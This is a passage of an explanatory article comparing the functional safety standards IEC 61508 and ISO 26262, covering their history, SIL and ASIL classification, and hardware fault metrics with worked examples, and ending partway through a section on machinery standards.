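# ISO 26262 and IEC 61508: how car safety standards grew out of general functional safety

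## IEC 61508 and how the car industry adapted its lifecycle

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, including their software, in road vehicles. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such systems behaving correctly. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat provides functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat does not, even though it protects against the same hazard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gives this example in a short guide to IEC 61508, its standard for safety-related electronics in any industry (IEC, 2004). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published ISO 26262 in 2011 as the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508.

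Both standards prescribe a safety lifecycle, the ordered set of safety activities from first concept to decommissioning. The IEC 61508 lifecycle grew out of industrial process control, and carmakers had several difficulties applying it to cars.

### Safety functions and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 begins with the equipment under control, meaning the plant or machine whose hazards must be reduced, such as a reactor or a press. This equipment usually already has an ordinary control system. Analysts work out how often each hazardous event would happen with only that control system in place, and what the consequences would be. If the risk is higher than the people responsible will tolerate, engineers add protection, such as a relief valve, a fire wall or an electronic system. An electronic system added for this purpose performs a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state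 or keeps it there.

IEC's guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a cleaner lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, an interlock cuts the motor's power and applies a brake, and the blade stops within one second. One requirement describes what this function does, and a second states how reliably it must do it. IEC uses four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, for the second requirement. Each level has a range of failure probability and a set of required methods. The interlock in this example has SIL 2.

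The arithmetic for a function that acts only when something goes wrong is short. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, a paper from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), writes $F_{np}$ for the frequency of the hazardous event without the safety function and $F_t$ for the frequency that people will tolerate. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then

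$$\text{PFD} = \frac{F_t}{F_{np}}$$

Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The trip that closes the feed valve can then fail at most once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band. IEC 61508 instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously, or that face a demand more than once a year or more than twice as often as technicians test them.

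| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A year has a little under ten thousand hours, so a function that faces about one demand a year falls in the same row by either measure. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of IEC 61508, does not allow anyone to claim a figure below the lower limits of the SIL 4 row for a single electronic safety system, because IEC regards those limits as the best that relatively complex electronics can achieve at present.

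Brown describes another rule that matters for cars. The plant's ordinary control system can stay outside the standard as long as analysts assume it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or roughly every eleven years. Anyone who wants to claim a lower failure rate must develop the control system to IEC 61508 as well. This suits a plant with a large, complicated controller and a small, simple trip, because most of the expensive, rigorous work can go into the trip.

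### Worn parts and wrong designs

The bands are reliability figures only for random hardware failures. These failures come from the physical degradation of a part, and engineers can give them a rate per hour. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, production or use, and they happen again whenever the same conditions recur.

*Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995), another HSE paper, describes a failure of the second kind. At a computer-controlled chemical plant, a reactor gas valve opened without a command from the program or an operator. The waste gas line ruptured and noxious gas escaped. Investigators eventually found that an interface card was missing a ground connection. Without it, the card's address was not unique, so the card responded to messages meant for a different one. The connection had been missing since the plant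 was commissioned six years earlier, but this did no harm until the plant reached one particular combination of states. Nothing had worn out, so component failure rates would not have predicted the accident.

HSE analysed 34 control-system incidents and assigned each a primary cause. Inadequate specification accounted for 15 (44.1 per cent), changes after commissioning for seven, design and implementation for five, operation and maintenance for five, and installation and commissioning for two. Brazendale infers that most control-system failures may originate in the specification, but the breakdown doesn't fully support this, since 15 of 34 is less than half. Brazendale also concedes that the sample is too small for statistical significance, and relies on software studies with similar findings. Still, specification and later changes together account for 22 of the 34 incidents, and more durable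 components would have done little to prevent those.

Tests at the end of a project do not help much either if the testers work from the same faulty specification. IEC therefore attached two kinds of requirement to each SIL. The first is numerical targets for random hardware failures, which designers meet with redundancy, built-in checks and periodic tests. The second is rules for systematic failures, which cover who reviews what, how people control changes and which design techniques they use. These rules are stricter at higher levels. For example, the 1995 draft recommended formal methods (mathematical specification of software) at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommended them at SIL 4.

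The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and that its requirements against them come from practical experience in industry. By convention, the standard still allows a developer to treat the numerical target for the whole function as achieved once the function satisfies every requirement. A SIL 3 claim for a piece of software is therefore mostly a claim about how people made it, rather than a failure rate observed over ten million hours of operation.

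### Where the two standards came from

Germany had rules for safety equipment in process plants long before the IEC did. In *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, Ross (2016) traces these rules back to VDI/VDE 2180, a 1966 guideline on safeguarding such plants. Its editors added a distinction between operating and safety equipment in 1984. A later standard, DIN V 19250, sorted requirements into eight classes using a risk graph, a decision tree for judging risk without numbers. DIN V VDE 0801 followed in 1990 with principles for computers in safety-related systems.

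Britain's HSE issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry* in 1981 and a much fuller set of guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. According to Brazendale, feedback on the guidelines showed a demand for a generic standard, which led to the work at IEC. The 1995 draft, then numbered IEC 1508, already had seven parts, and its hardware part resembled VDE 0801. IEC expected to finish in 1997 but published the first edition, as IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000. The second edition came out in April 2010.

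Voting on the final draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but in the middle of that month a standards catalogue still listed IEC's third edition of Part 1 (2026) as in development and the 2010 text as published. The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The revision of Part 1 adds detail on staff competence and on how independent the people who check safety work must be from those who did it.

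The car industry began adapting IEC 61508 before IEC had finished it. According to *System safety in hybrid and electric vehicles* (Ward, 2011), MISRA, a British motor-industry consortium, published guidelines in 1994 that interpreted the emerging standard for vehicles. German carmakers took notice in 2001, when IEC 61508 became a German standard. Correspondence between the carmakers' association and the technical inspection bodies led to a working group, AK16, within FAKRA, the German committee of vehicle manufacturers and equipment suppliers. By 2004 the group had a first outline and was in touch with committees abroad, especially in France.

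ISO's working group first met in Berlin, from 31 October to 2 November 2005. Ross's book gives the year as 2015, an obvious misprint because the standard came out in 2011. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and people still called the document the "FAKRA-Norm". ISO released a public draft in July 2009 and the finished standard in November 2011. Ward reports that by then the draft was already considered the state of the art in Europe, North America and Japan. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), extended the requirements to trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles and added guidance for semiconductors. Work on the third edition is under way. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 10, the guidelines volume, so voting should close in early January 2027.

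### Validation, production and suppliers

In clause 4.1 of the 2018 edition of that guidelines volume, ISO explains why the car industry could not simply apply IEC 61508. The clause imposes no requirements, but it lists ISO 26262's departures from IEC 61508 and gives a reason for each.

One difference between the two standards is when they place safety validation, the final check that the system does what the hazard analysis called for. In the IEC 61508 lifecycle, a company builds and tests a safety system, installs it in the plant, and only then validates that particular installation, including its pipes and wiring. A carmaker cannot work this way because it builds the same system many thousands of times and sells it to people who drive it anywhere. ISO 26262 therefore places validation before the release for series production. In Europe, Ward notes, validation often runs alongside type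 approval, the statutory procedure for clearing a new model.

ISO overstates slightly when it describes IEC 61508 as aimed at single or low-volume systems. IEC's 2004 guide already listed anti-lock brakes and engine management among its examples, and IEC's 2025 voting draft of Part 1 includes a note that the standard can also apply to high-volume production. The objection to the order of activities is still valid.

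After a carmaker has validated a design, each car still has to be built to match it. ISO 26262 therefore adds requirements for production, in Part 7, whereas by ISO's account IEC 61508 has none. The missing ground connection at the chemical plant affected two valves on one site, but the same mistake in an assembly instruction would be repeated in every car built from it. ISO's guidelines address this partly through "safety-related special characteristics", which are properties of a part or a manufacturing step, such as the tightness of a bolt, whose deviation could undermine safety. Developers have to identify them and specify how the factory will control and monitor them.

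Mistakes are also harder to catch after a car is sold. A plant operator can test a trip every few months, and the per-demand figures in the SIL table depend on that testing. Ward points out that cars get only limited formal maintenance, and that in 2011 few if any systems collected data on in-service incidents that might involve safety-related electronics. More of the safety work therefore has to happen before release.

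Car development is also spread over many companies. A supplier may deliver the complete engine controller, with a chip from a second firm and software from a third, and IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for managing development across such a chain. ISO 26262 requires a Development Interface Agreement, in which customer and supplier agree who will do each safety activity and what evidence each will give the other. It also allows a "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops before it is intended for a particular vehicle. The supplier works from assumed safety requirements, and whoever builds the component into a car must check that the assumptions hold for that car.

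### The electronic throttle

The difference with the widest consequences is in how the two standards treat safety functions. IEC 61508 explicitly designates certain functions as safety functions, whether they sit in a separate protection system or in the plant's controls. ISO objects that engineers cannot always distinguish safety functions from other functions in a car, because the vehicle's safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave.

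ISO 26262 starts from the item, which is the system or systems that carry out a function of the vehicle. Analysts ask what could happen if the item malfunctioned, and they grade each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. An event that is serious enough receives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and at least one safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement. Developers refine each goal in stages. The functional safety concept specifies what functionality will achieve the goal, and the technical safety concept specifies how hardware and software will implement that functionality at system level. Developers then derive detailed hardware and software requirements from the technical safety concept.

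Ward illustrates the stages with electronic throttle control, in which a sensor reads the accelerator pedal and a controller sets the throttle. The example follows E-gas, a design approach that some European carmakers had shared for years.

- **Hazard:** the engine produces incorrect torque. It may pull harder than the driver asked, for instance.
- **Safety goal:** prevent incorrect torque.
- **Functional safety concept:** monitor the torque that the engine delivers, compare it with the demand, and limit it if the two differ significantly. The demand includes the pedal position and any requests from cruise control or stability control.
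- **Technical safety concept:** use plausibility checks in hardware and software, with redundant paths for shutting down the engine through both ignition and fuelling.

The torque monitor is the item in this list that most resembles IEC 61508's safety function, such as the trip on the pressure vessel. The trip closes the valve above a fixed pressure, whatever the operator was trying to do. No fixed limit would work for torque, because the torque a driver needs to overtake a lorry would be dangerous in a car park. The monitor has to compare torque with the demand, so it needs the pedal signal and the cruise-control requests, just as the controller does. When it intervenes, it also takes over the controller's job of setting torque. Making this system safe is therefore almost the same as making it work properly.

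Brown's formula is also hard to apply here, because it uses $F_{np}$, the frequency of the hazardous event when the equipment runs without its safety function. This quantity makes sense for the vessel. But if a throttle's safety function is to deliver the right torque, the engine delivers none without it, so there is no unprotected car to compare with. Brown accepts that the concept of risk reduction is of limited value for functions that work continuously. For these, IEC 61508 sets the target directly from the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event.

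Engineers can still use IEC 61508 in a car, and Ward reports that they have applied it directly. They could treat the bare controller as the control system and the monitor as the safety function. They could also follow IEC's guide, in which a control system may carry out safety functions itself and then counts as safety-related. This second approach loses the advantage of a small, separate trip, because the standard then covers the large, complicated controller. If the controller performs several safety functions, the requirements for the highest SIL among them apply to the whole controller, unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent of each other.

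ISO's committee attached the integrity level to the safety goal instead. In Ward's comparison, a SIL concerns the reliability of a safety function, while an ASIL concerns assurance that the item does not violate a safety goal. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its ASIL, whether it applies to the monitor or to the ordinary torque calculation. The staged concepts also suit the supply chain. The functional safety concept can be written without knowing the system's architecture, so the carmaker often writes it. The technical safety concept requires that knowledge, and the supplier often writes it.

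The method also covers devices whose only purpose is protection, such as the airbag, ISO's example in clause 4.1. One hazard is that the airbag deploys when there has been no crash, and the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that calls for it. The functional safety concept can add a redundant way of detecting a collision. The technical concept can then specify two independent accelerometers with different orientations and two independent firing circuits, so that the charge ignites only when both circuits close.

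Some parts of newer cars do look more like the plant in IEC 61508's model. Electric vehicles have high-voltage interlocks and fault detectors that guard against electric shock and are separate from the system that drives the wheels. Ward suggests that IEC 61508's model of a separate safety function may fit functions like these better.

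## Risk classes and hardware metrics: SIL and ASIL compared

IEC 61508 sets out what each SIL requires, but it does not prescribe how to decide which SIL a hazard needs, although Ward notes that many people believe it does. Each industry has to calibrate the standard's methods for itself by deciding what counts as a serious consequence or a tolerable frequency. ISO 26262, by contrast, has one classification scheme for all carmakers, who determine every ASIL from the same table.

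### Severity, exposure and controllability

A failure in a car does not always lead to an accident. ISO explains that the outcome depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard when it occurs and whether the people involved can still control the situation. Analysts therefore grade each hazardous event on three factors: severity (S), how badly people could be hurt; exposure (E), how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous; and controllability (C), how well the driver or anyone else involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

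| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
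| 4 | – | High probability | – |

An annex to Part 3 of the standard gives rough figures as guidance. E4 means more than 10 per cent of operating time, E3 means 1 to 10 per cent, and E2 means less than 1 per cent. An event is C1 if about 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could.

An event with a zero in any column needs no ASIL. For other events, analysts use the table below, where each cell gives the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order. QM stands for quality management and means that the company's ordinary quality system is enough.

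| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| S2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| S3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

As a shortcut, you can add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

The failure rate of the electronics does not affect the ASIL. Exposure describes the driving situation, not how often a component breaks. Brown's formula for the pressure vessel needed the frequency of the hazardous event, whereas engineers using the ASIL table assume the failure has occurred and grade what could follow.

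The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied the scheme to steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In one of NHTSA's examples, a car on a country road steers by itself at 100 to 130 km/h and hits an oncoming vehicle. The grades are S3, E4 and C3, so the event gets ASIL D. Changing one grade at a time gives:

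- **Severity:** C if the injuries are severe but survivable (S2), and B if they are light or moderate (S1).
- **Exposure:** C at E3, B at E2 and A at E1.
- **Controllability:** C if drivers can normally cope (C2), and B if they can cope easily (C1).

A single change brings this event down to QM only if it lowers a grade to zero. Other hazards of the same steering system received lower ratings. Misleading feedback through the steering wheel got ASIL B, and unwanted drag from the rear wheels got ASIL A. Analysts grade each hazard in many driving situations and assign it the highest resulting ASIL.

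The ASIL also depends on which item the analysts assess. In a companion assessment of automated lane centring, NHTSA notes that unintended sideways motion may get a lower ASIL as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because the analysts can assume that the driver still has working steering when the brakes cause the motion.

Exposure and controllability ratings often rest on judgement. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for NHTSA, notes that a sound controllability rating would need tests on a representative sample of drivers, using the actual warnings and controls. The details of those warnings and controls usually don't exist yet when analysts set the ASIL. The report gives the example of a car leaving a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on. The radar may fail to slow the car enough,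 and the car could hit the vehicle ahead. The severity is S3, but with E2 and C0 or C1 the scenario is rated QM.

Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone where there are no valid data. In ISO's table, that amounts to assuming E4 and C3, so every potentially fatal event would be rated D and the scheme could no longer rank them. The cruise-control example also does not quite fit, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, and a radar that cannot see round a bend has not malfunctioned. But the complaint about missing data applies to real malfunctions too. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineering association SAE, aims to make the judgements more consistent. It gives a recommended method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

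### A car with no driver

Controllability depends on someone being there to take control. Helen Monkhouse, an automotive safety engineer, writes in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that automotive safety practice assumes a driver who is in control and responsible for safety. The committee behind ISO 26262 made the same assumption. According to Ward, its members often cited the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and treated autonomous operation as out of scope.

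NHTSA's lane-centring assessment still applied the ASIL scheme to the five usual levels of automation. At Level 1 the system helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver under set conditions, and Level 5 never needs one. NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for automated vehicles. It chose C3, the most cautious grade, for Levels 4 and 5, partly because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals.

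A sudden loss of lane centring is ASIL B at Level 1 and ASIL D from Level 3 upwards. Four of the five hazards follow this pattern, while the fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, is D at every level. NHTSA graded Level 2 twice because drivers do not always supervise as they should. The four hazards stay at B with an attentive driver but rise to D with an inattentive one. One study that NHTSA cites found that distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after an alert, while others suggest that a driver's attention takes around ten seconds to return to the road.

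So the table still works without a driver, but it distinguishes less between hazards. At C1, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure are QM, while at C3 only three are. Controllability is open to some argument because ISO's definition includes passengers and people outside the car. An analyst could claim C2 for a slow shuttle that pedestrians can easily avoid. Another onboard system might also prevent harm, but NHTSA did not count on one because no rule requires it.

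A higher ASIL does not determine what the car should do after a failure. In a related conference paper, Becker describes power steering that switches off its electronics after a fault, leaving the driver with purely mechanical steering. This is safe only if someone is holding the wheel. Becker's alternatives are steering that keeps working after any first electronic fault, or a second system that can take over, such as one that turns the car by braking the wheels on one side.

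### Why ASILs do not translate into SILs

Both standards have four levels, but the levels do not correspond one to one. Ward very approximately matches ASIL A, B and D to SIL 1, 2 and 3. ASIL C falls between SIL 2 and SIL 3 because its requirements resemble SIL 3 for specification and design but SIL 2 for integration and testing. ISO 26262 has no counterpart to SIL 4.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches levels from several industries differently, by approximate failure rate per hour. It puts ASIL D beside SIL 4, and ASIL B and C beside SIL 3. Both this match and Ward's are reasonable because they compare different things. ISO's proposed limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D is $10^{-8}$ per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 band. Ward compares the requirements as a whole, most of which concern how people specify, design and test the system.

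The main reason ISO gives for not using SILs is that IEC 61508 states a SIL in probabilistic terms, whereas an ASIL is mainly about preventing systematic failures, with some probabilistic targets attached. Each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below, but the ASIL targets don't follow this pattern. ISO proposes the same hourly failure limit for ASIL B and C, and none for ASIL A.

The mismatch between SILs and ASILs matters for companies that sell the same component to several industries. A SIL is supposed to mean the same risk reduction everywhere, so a machine builder should be able to take a SIL 3 motor controller from the car industry and use it wherever SIL 3 or less is enough. Ward expects such reuse to be a major challenge when the controller has an ASIL instead. The buyer would have to check the evidence against IEC 61508 rather than convert the ASIL to a SIL.

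### How each standard scores hardware

Failure-rate data for electronic parts vary widely, so an hourly failure rate alone is weak evidence that a design is sound. Both standards therefore also set limits on the architecture. They express failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours.

IEC 61508's measure is the safe failure fraction (SFF), the share of an element's failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. With $\lambda_S$ for the rate of safe failures, $\lambda_{DD}$ for dangerous detected ones and $\lambda_{DU}$ for dangerous undetected ones,

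$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\sum\lambda_S + \sum\lambda_{DD}}{\sum\lambda_S + \sum\lambda_{DD} + \sum\lambda_{DU}}$$

The standard combines this with hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults that the hardware can suffer and still perform the safety function. A single channel has a tolerance of 0. The 2010 edition sets these limits for complex elements, such as microprocessors, whose failure behaviour nobody can fully predict:

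| SFF | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Simple elements with well-understood failures, such as a relay, can usually claim one level more.

ISO 26262 sorts faults differently. A single-point fault directly violates the safety goal and occurs in a part that no check covers. If a check covers the part, the faults it misses are residual faults. A multiple-point fault is dangerous only in combination with another fault, and it is latent if no check detects it and the driver does not notice it. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016) illustrates this with electric power steering. The circuit that drives the steering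 motor fails dangerously at a rate of 28 FIT. A current check catches 90 per cent of these failures and cuts the power through a relay, which leaves 2.8 FIT as residual faults. A broken relay is not dangerous by itself, but it stops the check from cutting the power, so the system tests the relay at every start.

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) and the latent fault metric (LFM) are

$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum(\lambda_{SPF} + \lambda_{RF})}{\sum\lambda}$$

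$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{\sum\lambda_{MPF,latent}}{\sum(\lambda - \lambda_{SPF} - \lambda_{RF})}$$

where $\lambda_{SPF}$, $\lambda_{RF}$ and $\lambda_{MPF,latent}$ are the rates of single-point, residual and latent multiple-point faults, and $\lambda$ is the total rate for each part that matters to safety. A third measure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is the average hourly probability that such failures violate the safety goal. The 2018 edition proposes these targets:

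| | ASIL B (recommended) | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| LFM | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
| PMHF | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

A company may justify other values, for instance by citing a similar design with a good record. ISO also accepts a separate evaluation of each fault in place of the PMHF. The numbers could change in the third edition, because ISO is balloting a new draft of the hardware part.

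Because the SPFM is a share and the PMHF is a rate, hardware can meet the target for one and miss the target for the other. For one of its automotive chips, Texas Instruments (2021) gives a PMHF of 3.67 FIT, well within the limit for ASIL D, but an SPFM of 80.75 per cent, which is too low even for ASIL B. These figures do not disqualify the chip, because the targets apply to the whole item and checks elsewhere in the car can detect some of the chip's faults.

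### One design under both standards

A hypothetical design has a single controller and a separate monitor. The controller fails at 500 FIT, of which 200 FIT are safe and 300 FIT are dangerous. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous failures, or 297 FIT, and misses the other 3 FIT. The monitor itself fails at 80 FIT and has no self-test. The example assumes that all the monitor's failures are silent and independent of the controller's, and that the monitor acts quickly enough to prevent the hazard. ISO 26262 gives no credit in these metrics for a slower check.

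$$\text{SPFM} = 1 - \frac{3}{580} = 99.5\%$$

$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{80}{580 - 3} = 86.1\%$$

The SPFM passes for ASIL D, but the LFM fails. It would be good enough for ASIL C.

The PMHF starts with the 3 FIT that the monitor misses. We add to this the cases in which the monitor has already failed when the controller produces a fault that it should have caught. In Compliance Magazine uses 9,500 hours as a typical working life for a car. The average probability that the monitor has failed during that time is about half of $80 \times 10^{-9} \times 9{,}500$, or 0.00038. Multiplying this by 297 FIT gives 0.11 FIT. The PMHF is therefore about 3.1 FIT, which passes easily.

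Under IEC 61508, 3 FIT of undetected dangerous failures is $3 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 4 band. The controller's SFF is (200 + 297)/500, or 99.4 per cent. But the monitor only detects faults and cannot take over from the controller, so the fault tolerance is 0 and the table limits this complex element to SIL 3. Claiming SIL 4 would require a second channel.

The same design therefore has different weaknesses under the two standards. Under IEC 61508, its lack of redundancy limits the SIL it can claim, and the controller's SFF does not include the monitor's own failures. Under ISO 26262, the design fails at ASIL D because nothing tests the monitor. The forthcoming edition of IEC 61508-2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions.

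Now add a self-test at every start that finds 90 per cent of the monitor's faults. Only 8 FIT remain latent:

$$\text{LFM} = 1 - \frac{8}{577} = 98.6\%$$

The design now meets all three targets for ASIL D. The PMHF has only fallen from 3.1 to 3.0 FIT, so the problem that made the first version fail the LFM target contributed just a tenth of a FIT. The contribution is this small because the calculation assumes a short working life and independent faults. Over 50,000 hours, which is plausible for a taxi, it would be about 0.6 FIT. If the controller and the monitor shared a faulty power supply, the calculation would not hold at all. In Compliance Magazine warns that analysts tend to treat correlated events as independent. The LFM does not depend on the car's working life, and it requires designers to deal with a monitor that can fail unnoticed.

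The calculations are easy for a system with two components. However, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) warns that automated vehicles need hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car controllers, which makes many of the standard's detailed analyses very burdensome or even impossible.

### Padding the percentages

Stephen Thomas, a member of the IEC 61508 committee, sees the SPFM and LFM as combining older IEC concepts. The SPFM is close to the SFF, except that it also counts multiple-point faults as harmless. In *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, Thomas calls the SFF somewhat notorious for inspiring "numbers games" and wonders whether the car industry will do better.

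Designers can game the SFF because safe failures raise it. Suppose the monitor in our example caught only 98 per cent of the controller's dangerous failures. Then 6 FIT would go undetected, the SFF would be 494/500, or 98.8 per cent, and the cap would drop to SIL 2. A designer could now add parts to the controller whose failures, totalling 100 FIT, all shut it down safely. The SFF would rise to 594/600, exactly 99 per cent, and the cap would return to SIL 3, even though the same 6 FIT would still go undetected.

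ISO 26262's metrics have the same flaw. Adding 223 FIT of safe failures to the original design would raise the LFM from 86 to 90 per cent, enough for ASIL D, without any self-test. The only change on the road would be more frequent shutdowns, and a sudden shutdown in a car can be a hazard with its own ASIL.

Both standards restrict what engineers may count in the hardware metrics. ISO 26262 includes only safety-related hardware, and since 2010 IEC 61508 has excluded failures that have no effect on the safety function. These rules stop designers from improving the metrics by adding irrelevant parts, but not by adding parts that cause needless shutdowns.

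The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also introduced an alternative, called Route 2H, that does not use the SFF. The failure rates must come from field experience with the same kind of element in a similar application, and the designer must show with 90 per cent confidence that the design meets its hourly target. In complex elements, built-in checks must catch at least 60 per cent of dangerous failures, a share known as the diagnostic coverage. The route also sets a minimum fault tolerance for each SIL, which for functions that work continuously is 1 for SIL 2 and SIL 3, and 2 for SIL 4. The example's single controller has a tolerance of 0, so on this route it could reach only SIL 1, even if its designer added more safe failures.

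## Process, machinery and rail standards

IEC meant committees for particular products and industries to write their own standards from IEC 61508, and the scope of the forthcoming edition lists this as a first objective. ISO 26262 is one such standard. Process plants, machinery and railways have others, and all three sectors still use SILs. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, does not derive from IEC 61508, because its first version, from the early 1980s, predates IEC 61508.

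### Process plants

IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that bring an industrial process to a safe state. IEC (2016) describes Part 1 as the process industry's implementation of IEC 61508. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997), a paper from HSE and the oil company BP, reports that the committee started from the draft of IEC 61508, replaced some terms with ones that plant staff would recognise, and kept the structure. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), a bundle of the whole series dated February, contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment, so that edition is still current.

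IEC 61508 needed little change for process plants because they fit its model of a separate protection system that rarely acts. Wilson and Black note that safety functions requiring continuous control are rare in this industry.

Neither standard sets a tolerable level of risk, because law and policy differ between countries. A company chooses its own target and then works out how much protection it needs, often with layer-of-protection analysis. Suppose that something starts a dangerous pressure rise in a reactor 0.2 times a year. An operator who responds to an alarm will usually stop it, but this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The vessel would then burst at a rate of

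$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per year}$$

If the company will tolerate one burst in a million years, the safety instrumented system can have a probability of failure on demand of at most

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{10^{-6}}{2 \times 10^{-4}} = 0.005$$

which is SIL 2. This is Brown's formula again, with the alarm and the relief valve already counted in $F_{np}$.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm uses the sensor whose failure started the pressure rise, it cannot be counted as a protection layer, and the requirement tightens to 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

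Each layer must also prevent the particular harm that the analysts are studying. Wilson and Black describe a batch reactor whose computer was meant to increase the cooling water after someone added a catalyst. The program also froze every controlled variable whenever a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the catalyst went in, so the cooling never increased. The reactor overheated, and its relief valve discharged the contents into the air. The valve protected the vessel but did not prevent a release. Analysts who applied the same target of one in a million years to a release would have to leave the valve out of the example above, and the answer would be 0.00005, or SIL 4. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, so they would normally change the process instead.

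The company could also make the ordinary control system more reliable, since it often causes most of the demands on the protection system. If control failures cause nearly all the pressure rises, a better controller might cut them from 0.2 to 0.02 a year, and SIL 1 would then be enough. But 0.02 a year is about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is too low to claim for a control system outside the standard, so the company would have to treat the whole controller as a safety system. Wilson and Black thought this could sometimes be worth the cost, but expected significant resistance from the industry.

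The result also depends on how often technicians test the equipment. For a simple single-channel trip, the average PFD is roughly the rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests. A trip with 0.01 such failures a year has an average PFD of 0.005 if technicians test it annually. If they test it every two years, the average PFD doubles to 0.01, which is too high for SIL 2.

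Assessors mostly come from the company whose work they check. IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. Wilson and Black expected third-party assessment only for the highest SILs or the most serious consequences.

### Machinery

Machine builders can choose between IEC 62061, which uses SILs, and ISO 13849-1, which uses five performance levels from a (the lowest) to e. The current text of IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery* (2026), combines the 2021 edition with amendments from 2024 and March 2026. ISO published the fourth edition of ISO 13849-1 in 2023. Both standards deal with hazards such as crushing and cutting. A typical safety function stops the machine when someone opens a guard.

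IEC 62061 is a sector standard within the framework of IEC 61508. To find the required SIL, analysts score how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and how likely people are to avoid the harm. They add these three scores and look up the total against severity in a table. ISO 26262 uses a similar method to assign ASILs, but it does not consider how likely the failure is.

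ISO 13849-1 has an older ancestor. EN 954-1, a European standard from 1996, sorted control circuits into five categories by their architecture:

- **B:** components that suit the expected conditions.
- **1:** as B, but with well-tried components and principles.
- **2:** a single channel that the machine tests at intervals.
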